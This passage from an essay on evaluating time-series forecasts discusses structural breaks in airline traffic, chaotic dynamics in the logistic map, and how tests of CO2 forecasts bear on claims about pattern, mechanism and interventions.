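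The later breaks are different. In October 1978 the Airline Deregulation Act began to remove federal control over domestic fares and routes. Passenger numbers rose 15% in 1979, then fell to 286 million in 1981 amid high fuel prices, a recession and an air traffic controllers' strike. The yearly totals alone can't separate these causes. After the attacks of September 2001, the government closed US airspace for several days, and passenger numbers for the year were 7% lower than in 2000. They did not exceed the 2000 level until 2004. The pandemic cut passenger numbers by 60% in 2020, and the April total was 96% lower than in April 2019.

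A model that had perfectly learned the previous decade's trend and yearly cycle in passenger counts would still have made enormous errors for 2020, as would any other model that used only past counts. These errors are therefore almost no evidence about whether the model had captured the structure that existed up to 2019. One useful sign that a disruption caused the failure is that the seasonal-naive forecast fails at the same time and about as badly, so the model's error relative to this baseline changes much less than its MSE. Another is that the same form of model fits again, with new parameter values, after the disruption.

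It makes sense to state which regularities a model is supposed to have captured and for which period, and then to test it on a stretch in which they continued. If a model of air travel had to include recessions, wars and epidemics to count as having captured the structure, no forecaster could pass. But evidence that the process has changed must come from outside the forecast, such as a new law or closed airports, because a researcher who infers a change from the errors alone can excuse any failure.

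### Chaos and errors that grow

Even when nothing about the process changes, the correct equations can give useless long forecasts. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until two histories that began almost identically have nothing in common. A standard example is the rule

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t),$$

which keeps x between 0 and 1. Writing x as sin²(πφ) shows how the errors grow, because each step of the rule then doubles φ and drops the whole-number part. If a forecaster's starting value of φ is wrong by one millionth, the error is two millionths after one step, four millionths after two, and about half a full turn after 19.

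| Step | True system | Forecast with the correct rule | Error in φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.142910 | 0.142912 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.02565 | 0.02562 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 0.823 | 0.825 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.03 |
| 19 | 0.179 | 0.759 | 0.52 |

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends accurate prediction by only ten steps, because the error doubles at each step and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

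The MSE is then misleading, because at long horizons the exact law has twice the expected squared error of a constant forecast. In the long run, x has a mean of ½ and a variance of ⅛. Once the forecast has diverged from the true system, the two behave like independent draws, so the expected squared error is twice the variance, or 0.25. Always predicting ½ gives an expected squared error of 0.125.

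Researchers who study chaotic systems therefore score long forecasts by their statistics. Under this rule, x is below ¼ exactly a third of the time in the long run for almost every starting value, so a learned model should reproduce that share even though it cannot predict when x will be low. Similarly, meteorologists judge weather forecasts day by day for up to about two weeks, but judge climate models by averages, variability and the frequency of extremes.

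Long-run statistics are a weaker test of structure than short-horizon prediction. A program that drew independent random numbers from the right distribution would match every histogram without containing any rule. It would fail at predicting one step ahead, where the correct rule is almost exact and the random draws have an MSE of 0.25. So a model of a chaotic system needs to be tested on both short-horizon prediction and long-run statistics.

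Exponential growth also magnifies small errors, but in a more orderly way. If the true quantity grows as $e^{rt}$ and the model's rate is r + δ, the forecast is $e^{\delta t}$ times the true value. If the true yearly rate is 0.11 and the model's is 0.12, the forecast is 11% too high after ten years and 65% too high after fifty, even though the model has the right form and nearly the right coefficient. The errors all have the same sign and grow smoothly, so a researcher can often recognise them from a plot of error against horizon.

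### Three claims a pass might support

Someone who reports a good CO2 forecast could mean that the model matches the pattern, that it contains the mechanism, or that it would predict the effect of an intervention such as a cut in emissions, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The parabola supports a claim about the pattern only up to a stated horizon. Testing it at several horizons and from several cutoff dates would show whether the result depended on one lucky period. Extending it backwards is just as easy and is a much stricter test. Going back in time, the parabola falls to a minimum of 298 ppm around 1921, then rises to about 630 ppm in 1750, when the true CO2 level was about 280 ppm. Even as a description of the pattern, it fails outside the period of steady industrial growth. For a pretrained model, a claim about the pattern also requires some assurance that the test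 values were not in its training data.

A claim about the mechanism requires examining the fitted form. Rust, Rotty and Marland (1979), in *Inferences Drawn From Atmospheric Data*, described the Mauna Loa record as a constant pre-industrial level plus an exponential rise and a set of cycles. The fitted growth rate of the exponential was nearly identical to the growth rate of CO2 production, which they had calculated separately. This match is evidence that a forecast score cannot provide, because the production rate comes from outside the series. It isn't conclusive, since many things grew exponentially at similar rates in the decades after the war.

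The mechanism should also account for departures from the trend. Jones and Cox (2005), in *On the significance of atmospheric CO2 growth rate anomalies in 2002–2003*, used a regression on emissions and El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It accounted for variations in the CO2 growth rate at Mauna Loa except in 1992, 1993 and 2003. Growth was low in 1992 and 1993, after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo, and high in 2003, when forest fires probably contributed. Because the regression has named causes as inputs, its errors point to missing causes in a way that a large residual from a model of date alone does not.

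The same distinction matters in a dispute about CO2 growth from 2002 to 2014. Keenan and colleagues reported in 2016 that the growth rate had paused because land plants were absorbing more CO2. Rasmussen replied that a pause was unlikely, since the newer Gaussian process model showed the decade-averaged growth rate rising from 1.98 to 2.42 ppm a year over the period. This is a good argument about the pattern, but it leaves open whether plants absorbed more than before, because emissions were also rising fast and the model includes neither emissions nor plants.

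When researchers know the mechanism in advance, they can check whether a method finds it. They can generate data from a known process, as Duvenaud and colleagues did with their seven kernels, or train a model on data that follow a known law and then probe it, as Vafa and colleagues did. A method that fails on synthetic data should not get credit for finding the mechanism in real data. Success on synthetic data makes success on real data more plausible, but only if the real process resembles the synthetic ones.

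To predict the effect of an intervention, a model needs at least an input that someone could change. If all emissions stopped tomorrow, a forecast that depends only on the date would stay the same until new measurements arrived. The Met Office forecasts each year's rise in CO2 from emissions and sea surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific, so it can estimate what would happen under other conditions. It forecast a rise of 2.26 ppm for 2025, and 2.41 ppm when it left out the cooling effect of La Niña.

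It is surprisingly hard to check against events whether a forecasting method responds correctly to a change in emissions. The Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2020* predicted a yearly average of 414.2 ± 0.6 ppm, and NOAA measured 414.21. The pandemic reduced emissions after the forecast was made, and the Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2021* gives a revised version for 2020 that allows for this. Total emissions were about 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and 2.1 billion tonnes correspond to 1 ppm. A 6% cut would therefore remove about 0.3 ppm of emissions and lower the concentration by about 0.15 ppm, since roughly half of emitted carbon stays in the air. That is too small to detect when the forecast's uncertainty is 0.6 ppm, so the good score for 2020 does not test how the method responds to emissions.

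Larger changes make better tests. The Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027* predicts that an unprecedented El Niño will push the rise in CO2 towards record levels. If that happens, a model that includes sea temperatures should beat one that uses only the date, and by more than the usual uncertainty. Experiments are better still where possible. Kasahara and colleagues compared their models' response to slower ships with an engineering formula and found that the response was wrong, even though the yearly fuel totals were accurate.

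The three claims do not form a strict hierarchy. A regression on emissions may predict the effect of a cut quite well without representing photosynthesis, while a model with the right mechanism may predict it badly because one coefficient is wrong.

### A graded battery of tests

Defenders of extrapolation tests can reply that these ambiguities mostly affect single scores, and that the pattern of passes and failures across many tests of increasing difficulty will usually show what went wrong. FLUXtrapolation and SimpleTimeBench are partly built on this idea. The cases above give it considerable support, since each produces a different pattern.

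| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accurate one step ahead and in long-run statistics, wrong in detail far ahead | the process is chaotic |
| Errors of one sign that grow smoothly with the horizon | a coefficient is slightly wrong |
| All models and baselines fail from the same date | the process changed |
| Accurate forwards, wrong backwards or in a probe | the model matches the pattern without the mechanism |

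But the number of tests a model passes is a poor measure of the total evidence. Suppose a model with the right structure passes each test with probability 0.9 and a model without it passes with probability 0.5. One pass multiplies the odds in favour of the structure by 1.8. Four passes multiply them by 10.5 if the tests are independent, but by only 1.8 if a model that passes one always passes the others. The parabola's good forecasts at 5, 10, 15 and 20 years are close to the second case, because they are all accurate for the same reason. A backward test, a probe or a test under changed conditions would add much more evidence than a forecast at a fifth horizon, because a model without the structure would need separate luck to pass it.

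For many real series, tests of this kind do not exist. There is only one atmosphere, and the airline record is a single run of 144 months. Researchers can add synthetic series, but the argument then depends on how closely they resemble the real process. A probe also requires someone to name the candidate mechanism first, a limitation of their method that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. If nobody has thought of the true mechanism, the tests can reject the candidates without identifying it.

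Tests of the same forecast can also give conflicting results. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) used the forecasting program Prophet to extend global emissions from September to the end of the year, and checked the method on 2021 to 2025. Prophet had a lower mean absolute error than the seasonal-naive forecast on daily values (2.63 million tonnes against 3.69 million), but a higher average error on the yearly total (154 million tonnes against 67 million). The true total was also outside Prophet's 68% interval in all five years. A researcher therefore has to decide which claim the forecast is meant to support before using the scores as evidence.
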